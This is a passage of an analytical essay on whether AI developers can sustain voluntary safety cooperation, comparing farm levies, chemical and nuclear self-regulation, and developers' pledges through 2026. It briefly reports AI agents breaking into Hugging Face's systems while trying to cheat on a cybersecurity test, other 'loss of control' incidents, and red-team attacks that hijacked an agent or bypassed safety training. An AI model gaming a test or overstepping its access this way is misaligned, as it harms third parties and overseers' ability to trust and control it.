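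Talk is most likely to work in the part of the racing range where rushing to release is only one of several stable outcomes and firms rush because each fears missing out. If each could convince the other that it would wait, both might want to keep the agreement. Choi and colleagues also find that firms are more likely to race when their technologies are similar. A rival's system is then likely to be safe whenever the firm's own is, so there is more to gain by reaching the market first. Sharing training methods could make systems more alike and so might slightly increase the pressure to release early.

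Their model assumes that a firm can undo a release. That is reasonable for a chatbot on the firm's own servers, but less so for a model that anyone can download.

In Tsoy's model of one supplier and its competing customers, rivalry encourages the customers to invest in safety. But it also reduces their profits, so they can have less to gain from safety, and total investment can fall.

The supplier's own shortfall can be large. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges its customers a subscription, so that it collects half the value of any improvement in safety. If each doubling of its safety data multiplies the benefit to customers by about 1.4, and the customers also do some safety training of their own, the formula implies that the supplier uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

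Together, the customers would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so none has a reason to pay for an improvement that its competitors will also receive. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy could help, and that a moderate minimum standard would raise safety, while a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market. Large customers could also pay into a joint fund for the common tests they want their suppliers to pass, which would leave the developers with less of the cost to share.

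## What voluntary programmes in other industries have achieved

Companies have tried voluntary cooperation for decades, with far more money at stake than students have in laboratory experiments. Egg producers paid for joint advertising, chemical companies promised to pollute less, and the operators of American nuclear plants let one another's engineers inspect their reactors.

### Farm levies that became compulsory

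The levy experiment imitated the American Egg Board's refundable levy, which paid for advertising from 1977 to 1987. Messer and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar of egg advertising returned between $1.80 and $6.70 to producers as a group. If a producer's share of the benefit matches its share of the market, one with 1% of sales gets back only 2 to 7 cents of each dollar it pays. An AI developer in the earlier example gets back 0.4 of each unit, so the egg producers had a stronger reason to free-ride. Even so, they still left about half the possible money in the fund in its eleventh year.

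Making contribution the default probably explains much of this success. But applying for a refund takes about the same effort whatever its size, so a default is more likely to keep small producers contributing than large ones.

*The Problem of Free Riding in Voluntary Generic Advertising* (Messer, Kaiser and Schulze, 2008) reports the levy experiment that reproduced the egg producers' decline. After the eleventh round, the students voted either to make the levy compulsory or to end the advertising. On average, 92.5% chose the compulsory levy, as 84% of egg producers had in 1988. The table shows what the 20 students in a session earned together, using figures from the 2004 version of the study.

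| How the group paid for advertising | Average profit per round | Share of the compulsory levy's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | $26 | 0% |
| Levy with refunds on request | $64 | 70% |
| Levy with refunds, cancelled if fewer than 70% of producers stayed in | $73 | 88% |
| Compulsory levy | $80 | 100% |

The ordinary voluntary levy averaged $64, but fell from $90 in the fourth round to $47 in the eleventh. The levy with a 70% threshold did not decline in this way. At the time, though, no producer group had funded its advertising with a threshold levy, and Messer and colleagues warn that such a levy could become fragile, because if producers learn to aim for exactly 70% participation, they will fall short about half the time.

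Messer and colleagues tested the threshold because compulsory levies faced legal challenges. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down a compulsory levy on mushroom growers because it violated their right to free speech. Organic milk producers may object to paying for advertisements that treat all milk as the same, and a developer that preferred its own safety methods might similarly resent paying for shared tests. But when the cut-flower industry replaced its compulsory levy with a voluntary one, its annual spending on promotion fell from an estimated $4.5 million to $2.5 million.

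The egg producers' vote supports the sceptics' view that a voluntary fund needs enforcement. It also suggests that firms may accept enforcement once they have seen the benefits of a fund and the free-riding. However, the 16% who voted against the compulsory levy had to pay it too, so the levy differed from a scheme that binds only firms that choose to join.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

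In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

Each company paid for its own improvements. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, including a continuing effort to reduce waste, but companies set their own targets. Every year, each chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, which required no outside check. Members could compare their progress at meetings, and the association relied on embarrassment to get the slowest members to improve. It could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

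In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

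Members were dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before, while members kept improving at about the same pace.

King and Lenox are more confident that the programme brought no benefit than that it did harm. When they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

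Firms chose whether to join, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members. A company that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have joined to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, addressed this by using conditions at a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join Responsible Care. The owner's Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons that have little to do with its own pollution, so researchers can compare it more fairly with non-member plants.

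They applied this method to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, member plants' air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. The final published estimate was a 15.9% increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution, about as much as the industry usually cuts in four years.

King and Lenox suggest that membership could lead a careless firm to reduce its efforts. Without the programme, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could tell the careful firms from the careless ones. Membership makes the firms look alike, so a careless one can point to its membership when critics complain. A pact that let every AI developer display the same badge could have the same effect.

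The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so this second study could have missed a modest benefit.

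These results suggest that auditing may not fix a weak agreement. The original codes described procedures but did not specify how much pollution a firm should cut. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme even if the company produces as much waste as before. A pact among AI developers could have the same problem if it required each firm to have a safety team and a risk policy but did not specify how many tests the team must run or what results would delay a release.

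The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, cited a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, which credited the programme's success to peer pressure from executives of leading firms. This pressure may have improved things that the pollution data don't capture, such as emergency planning, but it evidently did not make members cut emissions faster than other firms.

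### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the country has belonged ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

INPO's members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. These dues covered most of its $81.6 million budget in 2007. Members also lend staff. About a third of INPO's technical employees were on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months, and about 600 more people joined inspections and other short assignments in 2006.

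INPO teams of 15 to 20 people inspect each plant about every two years. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The chief executive hears the rating privately. Members exchange information about equipment failures and operating experience, but they don't receive one another's detailed inspection reports. They also agree not to use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage.

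If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it to the company's chief executive and then to its board. The last resort is suspension, which INPO had never used as of 2007. INPO notes that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer can also read the inspection reports, so a bad inspection can affect a company's insurance even if it stays a member.

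Insurance also gives the operators a reason to care about one another's safety. Devanney, a harsh critic of the government regulator, argues that nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made them one another's insurers. Suppose five AI developers likewise split the cost of any accident equally. If one firm caused 100 units of damage, each would pay 20, so the other four would want to know how it tested its systems. But the firm at fault would also pay 20 instead of 100, so it would have less reason to be careful. Shared insurance therefore needs inspections, or premiums that rise with each firm's risk.

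INPO reports large improvements since the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates were each about a seventh of what they had been.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The figures come from INPO, and because every operator joined, there are no non-members for comparison. The government also regulated the plants throughout. Some of the improvements also made money, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

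INPO's inspections also had a serious failure. In 2002, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO attributed the problem partly to weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which the inspections were supposed to detect.

Even so, the institute is the best evidence here that firms can organise an inspection system themselves. The firms set it up without waiting for a law, but they knew the government could close their plants.

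### The threat of regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules (US General Accounting Office, 1991). According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator. The regulator then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

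Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled such threats for pollution control in 1998. In their model, a firm agrees to cut pollution voluntarily if this costs less than it expects to lose from the law it might otherwise face. The government may also prefer an agreement because it avoids the cost and delay of passing a law. But if a law is unlikely, firms will accept only a weak agreement.

Suppose a new safety law would cost each of five developers 12 units, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of passing. Each developer's expected loss is 6, so each would spend up to 6 on a voluntary programme certain to prevent the law. If the chance were 10%, each would spend at most 1.2.

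Firms can still free-ride when a threatened law would apply to the whole industry, because one firm's effort helps protect all the others from the law. Suppose the voluntary programme costs each participant 5 units, and legislators will drop the law if at least three of the five developers take part. If exactly three do, each would save 5 by leaving but would then face an expected loss of 6 from the law, so all three stay, while the other two pay nothing. If the chance of the law fell to 40%, the expected loss would be 4.8, and the three would leave.

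Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a model by Dawson and Segerson with a similar result, in which enough firms cut pollution to keep a programme credible while others free-ride. Legislators could reduce the free-riding by insisting that all five developers take part, or by threatening only those that don't. The second option is safer because one firm can't ruin the agreement for everyone by refusing to join.

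The evidence for the theory is mixed. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme asked firms to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites a 1999 study that found significant reductions and a 2007 study in which the effect disappeared after the researchers allowed for changes over time. Members of Responsible Care did no better than other firms, even though that programme also had government regulation in the background.

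Firms may also use a voluntary programme to keep regulation away. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, resisted a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system and favoured voluntary practices instead, according to the oil spill commission. The US government imposed the rule only after the 2010 disaster, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach. The commission concluded that self-policing is an important supplement to government oversight but no substitute for it.

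The threat of regulation is more useful for some kinds of AI safety spending than for others. Developers that want a joint testing fund may welcome a law that makes everybody pay, as most egg producers did, so it would not work as a threat. They are more likely to fear a law that makes them delay a product to protect the public, so the threat of one could persuade them to act voluntarily.

### How AI developers compare

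In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King identifies three features of effective programmes: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, an impartial check on whether members comply, and a forum where members can change the rules. The nuclear institute had all three. Responsible Care held many meetings but lacked an impartial check in its early years, and adding one later brought no clear improvement.

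The leading AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways. There are even fewer of them, so they can more easily meet and notice who is missing. A disaster at one firm could also turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power.

Competition is the largest difference between nuclear power and AI development. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. INPO reports that members kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, so such a system can survive some rivalry. But nuclear plants all produce much the same electricity, and an operator doesn't get a better product by skipping maintenance. An AI developer that spends less on safety may release a more capable model before its rivals do.

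Rivalry would also make peer inspection harder. An engineer visiting another nuclear plant might learn how to maintain a pump, but one visiting a rival AI developer might learn how to train the next model. Developers could instead use inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and tell them which tests to repeat without showing them everything else. Developers would still need to agree on what counts as a good result, or they could end up certifying procedures rather than results, as the chemical industry did.

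The developers also have less to lose by leaving a pact. A nuclear operator that lost its membership would have trouble getting insurance, and one that ran a dangerous plant could lose its licence. No US agency licenses AI models in this way, and developers can sell them without comparable insurance. Until that changes, a pact would need its own penalties, such as forfeited deposits or the loss of large customers. Governments could also give developers the option egg producers used, through a law that makes a joint safety levy compulsory for all developers if a large majority vote for it.

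## What AI developers have pledged and kept

The US government has mostly asked AI developers for promises instead of requiring licenses for their models. Developers have made many since 2023, but none of those in the table came with an agreed penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge | Amount named | Conditional on rivals? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment, July 2023 | 20% of what it had secured by then | No | OpenAI |
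| White House commitments, 2023 | None | No | Nobody appointed |
| Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, 2023 | Over $10 million, including donations | Firms gave jointly | Anyone can see the grants |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | No | Readers of each firm's published policy |
| Anthropic's revised policy on pausing, February 2026 | None | Yes | Mainly Anthropic |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | None | No, though OpenAI was following Anthropic | The evaluators, within limits |
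| White House accord, September 2026 | None | No | An auditor each firm chooses |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks | No | Mainly Anthropic |

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was OpenAI's main research bet, but the company expected many other teams to contribute.

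The 20% promise was looser than it sounds because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. The company could also leave most of the promised computing until the fourth year, or count other teams' work toward the promise.

The team never received the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Fortune, May 2024). Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also said after leaving that OpenAI had not kept the commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20% of its computing resources on "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The 20% is of a much larger total, but "safety measures" could include work OpenAI would do anyway to sell its products.

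Fortune's sources were anonymous, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time. But the people who were supposed to use the computing power evidently didn't think they were getting it. This is similar to the earlier worry that a finance chief may not feel bound by a safety director's promise.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reply that they never recommended this kind of promise. OpenAI announced a number without agreeing anything with its rivals, and announcing numbers didn't raise average contributions in laboratory experiments either.

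### Commitments to governments

The White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

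In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

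A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so a company with a zero may still have kept its word. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the zeros also went to companies that mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

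The scores can also be too generous. A company either "advances AI safety research" or doesn't, so one that publishes a little can score as well as one that publishes a lot. The researchers' automated searches went back to the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so some of the evidence may predate their pledges.

The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regular contact between rivals may have helped them keep their promises. But they are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and all but one of the other companies signed later. Membership probably also counted directly towards the score, because one indicator was whether a company had a forum for sharing information.

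At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish policies defining which risks they consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. The commitments didn't specify a spending figure, and they let each company set its own risk thresholds. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a policy, but they have much more trouble checking whether it has measured a risk honestly.

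### Policies that the firm can rewrite

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The policy assigns models to safety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3.

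In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then its policy included general thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised in 2023. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company was therefore following its current policy, but only because it had rewritten the old one. A rival that had relied on the original promise would have been as disappointed by the revision as by a breach.

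In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this condition is that if Anthropic stops and its rivals don't, it may lose its place at the front without making the industry any safer. But when two developers are nearly level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause under such a policy. Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest in that situation.

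Anthropic made another conditional pledge in June 2026, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches essay *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Anthropic's conditional pledges also lack the outside party that Oechssler's depend on to carry them out.

### A joint fund of $10 million

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the closest thing AI developers have to the group account in a contribution game. It pays for independent research and for tests that everyone can use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors contributed to it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

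The fund's founding announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), described over $10 million in "initial funding" and said that more contributions were expected from other partners. The Forum took over the fund after the organisation managing it announced its own closure in June 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still put the total at over $10 million. Researchers had submitted more than 100 proposals for that group of grants, so there was no shortage of applicants.

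By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At that rate, it would spend as much as the joint fund about every three weeks. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, roughly 8,000 times as much as the fund.

This comparison exaggerates how much developers free-ride. They also produce shared safety work in-house whenever they publish a method or a test, and they may think they can do it better themselves. Some of Anthropic's $1 billion will presumably pay for research that helps its rivals. The fund's small size is better evidence that developers dislike giving others money to spend than that they are free-riding.

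The fund also had little to keep money coming in. The Forum's announcement mentioned further contributions but did not set up automatic payments like the egg producers' levy, so the fund provides little evidence about whether a default would work on AI developers.

### When one developer matches another

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each firm switched off some of its safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models behaved as well as its own or better, but two others showed worrying behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less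 good at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training.

Either firm would have gained very little by cheating on this agreement. Each could see immediately what it was getting from the other, and testing public models revealed few secrets. The firms cooperated without penalties, but a small exchange between two companies is the easiest case for voluntary cooperation.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down. He cited an incident from that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. This commitment was not conditional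 on what anyone else did.

Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would also have evaluators with employee-level access. Two other rivals praised the proposal but did not promise to copy it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

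Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

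Anthropic reached terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms, using CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
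|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with office space, company hardware and much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data, documents and researchers agreed for each assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Set topics, with about six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

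Zvi, a commentator on AI, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although checking this was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment covers a single training run. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

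OpenAI had also fired three employees in early October. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, staff who saw colleagues dismissed may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

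Anthropic has come closer to doing what it promised, though some of its arrangements are weaker than the one with METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval before it can publish. The first evaluator Anthropic announced was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has objected in an open letter to this kind of commercial tie.

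METR's access has already produced a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. That estimate would help rivals decide whether to believe Anthropic's talk of slowing down.

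METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without passing on technical secrets. It can't do this yet because it sees much more of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main terms. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards.

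The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Like the original codes of Responsible Care, the accord describes procedures instead of results. A company could set up all four layers and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous, as long as the company addressed the problem in a way it considered adequate. Almost all of the accord also concerns each company's own models, and only the meetings on standards would produce shared safety work.

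The accord brought in more firms. Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay without promising anything, and two weeks later he signed a promise to have an outside auditor. But the firms reached wide agreement by accepting a weaker commitment, since an auditor who checks a company's controls needs far less access than an evaluator embedded among its staff.

The weaker commitment may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it wrote that they supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, made 17 days before the accord. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' experiment, a low compulsory minimum led generous people to give less. OpenAI's fear of losing trade secrets would probably have limited the access even without the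 accord.

The weakness of the accord also fits the theory that firms offer little when they don't expect a law. Trump had rejected Amodei's call to slow down, so the companies had little reason to offer the White House more. State governments have been more demanding. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation, and they obtained 20 concessions from the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security.

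Those concessions are the closest any of these companies has come to making a commitment freely and then being bound by it. OpenAI chose to restructure, and it accepted obligations to officials who can sue. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. But the concessions bind only OpenAI, and an attorney general can demand such terms only when a company needs something in return.

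### A delay that outsiders can't easily see

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into more capable ones. None of these measures depended on what its rivals did.

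Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety, security and related work, on top of dozens who had already moved. These are real sacrifices if Anthropic would otherwise have trained the model in November.

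Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside could tell, because nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. The essay does concede that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed in October before selling shares, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Securities law may therefore have made this promise more believable than most, although it punishes lying about a delay and doesn't require one.

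METR's six people at Anthropic have access to internal systems, so they might also be able to check when training starts and whether researchers respect the 14 days. They would have more trouble checking the exemption for safety research, since Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so it is hard to tell whether investors thought the delay was expensive. If investors reward a company for being careful, a delay costs it less than Amodei suggests, and rivals have a selfish reason to do the same.

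Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. The proposal is for a future rule, so it costs OpenAI nothing until somebody adopts it.

Amodei doesn't think that voluntary steps are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. According to UA.News, he argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. His company, Anthropic, would benefit from such a law because rivals would have to bear costs that it has already accepted. The egg producers who voted for a compulsory levy were in much the same position.

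### What the developers would have done anyway

Nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without their promises. A developer is most likely to promise what it already plans to do, so a kept promise may have changed nothing. For example, OpenAI invited American government researchers to attack its ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement, and they found an attack that succeeded about 50% of the time in taking over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success for cooperation, and it was, but a company that sells such a product has good reason to want its flaws found even without an agreement.

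We can learn more from broken promises. OpenAI's 20% pledge and Anthropic's pledge to pause are evidence that making a promise publicly isn't enough to ensure a company keeps it once doing so becomes expensive. The promises may still have had some effect, since OpenAI might have given its alignment researchers even less without one.

The strongest evidence that one firm influenced another is Altman's reply to Amodei, which came almost immediately and used the same idea of employee-level access. But Altman also wrote that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed to reassure people whatever Anthropic did. Amodei's essay probably influenced the form of Altman's promise more than the decision to make one.

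The agreements OpenAI signed that November raise a similar doubt, because ITPro reports that they came after California had sued. But OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts with evaluators, so the lawsuit can't have been the original reason for them.

Amodei thinks competition for staff helps explain why rivals copy Anthropic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, some safety practices help recruiting enough that developers would adopt them without any pact. His evidence is his own experience, though, and Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Competition for staff also gives developers no reason to do safety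 work that applicants never hear about.

The pledges are a poor test of the strongest form of voluntary cooperation, because developers have talked and signed statements but haven't voted on how much each should spend or made contributing the default. The deposits and automatic penalties that supporters of binding agreements recommend are also untested.

Future pledges could be more informative. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, and on whether they are doing anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. An evaluator with employee-level access could check the latter by reading the company's plans and budgets from before the pledge.

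## Whether safety spending can be measured and lawfully discussed

In the contribution game, players usually see exactly how much everyone gave, and in versions that allow talk, they can discuss it freely. AI developers can't count on either, because the size of a safety budget depends on what the firm calls safety, and discussing it with rivals can lead to a lawsuit.

### What to count

Suppose each of the five developers promises 10 units of shared safety work. One contributes 6 but reports 10 by relabelling 4 units of ordinary product work as safety work. If the other four each contribute 10, it ends with 22.4 instead of 20, and they end with 18.4 each. If all five relabel 4 units, each ends with 16, although their accounts show full cooperation.

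| Unit | Example of a promise | How a firm could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50 million a year | Charge its own chips to the safety budget at the price customers pay instead of at cost |
| Staff | 100 safety researchers | Count engineers who spend one day a week on safety as full-time |
| Share of computing time | 5% of the total | Leave the computing that serves customers out of the total |
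| Results | 20 shared tests a year | Split one test into several, or publish only easy ones |

The share of computing time that a firm uses for safety depends on which total it is measured against. Suppose a firm uses 600 units of computing time to serve customers, 350 to develop models and 50 for safety. It can truthfully report that safety gets 5% of all its computing time or 12.5% of its research computing time.

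Some work is hard to classify as safety work or not, even for an honest firm. Leaving out papers on training with human feedback would cut Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers from 80 to about 49.

A pact could avoid some of these arguments by counting only increases over the previous year. But a firm that expected such a pact would have a reason to postpone safety work until after it signed. Counting only money spent outside the firm is simpler, but gives no credit for useful in-house work.

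Independent estimates of safety spending are scarce, and the companies' own figures are hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic gives a sum of money and a number of employees, while OpenAI gives a share of its computing power. These figures are unaudited promises and forecasts. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, that would pay for 200 researchers with no chips, or far fewer with the chips they need.

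### When players see the wrong number

Sanctions by fellow members worked well in Kroll and colleagues' experiment, where everyone could see who had broken the plan. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested sanctions when such information was unreliable. In some groups, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a free-rider.

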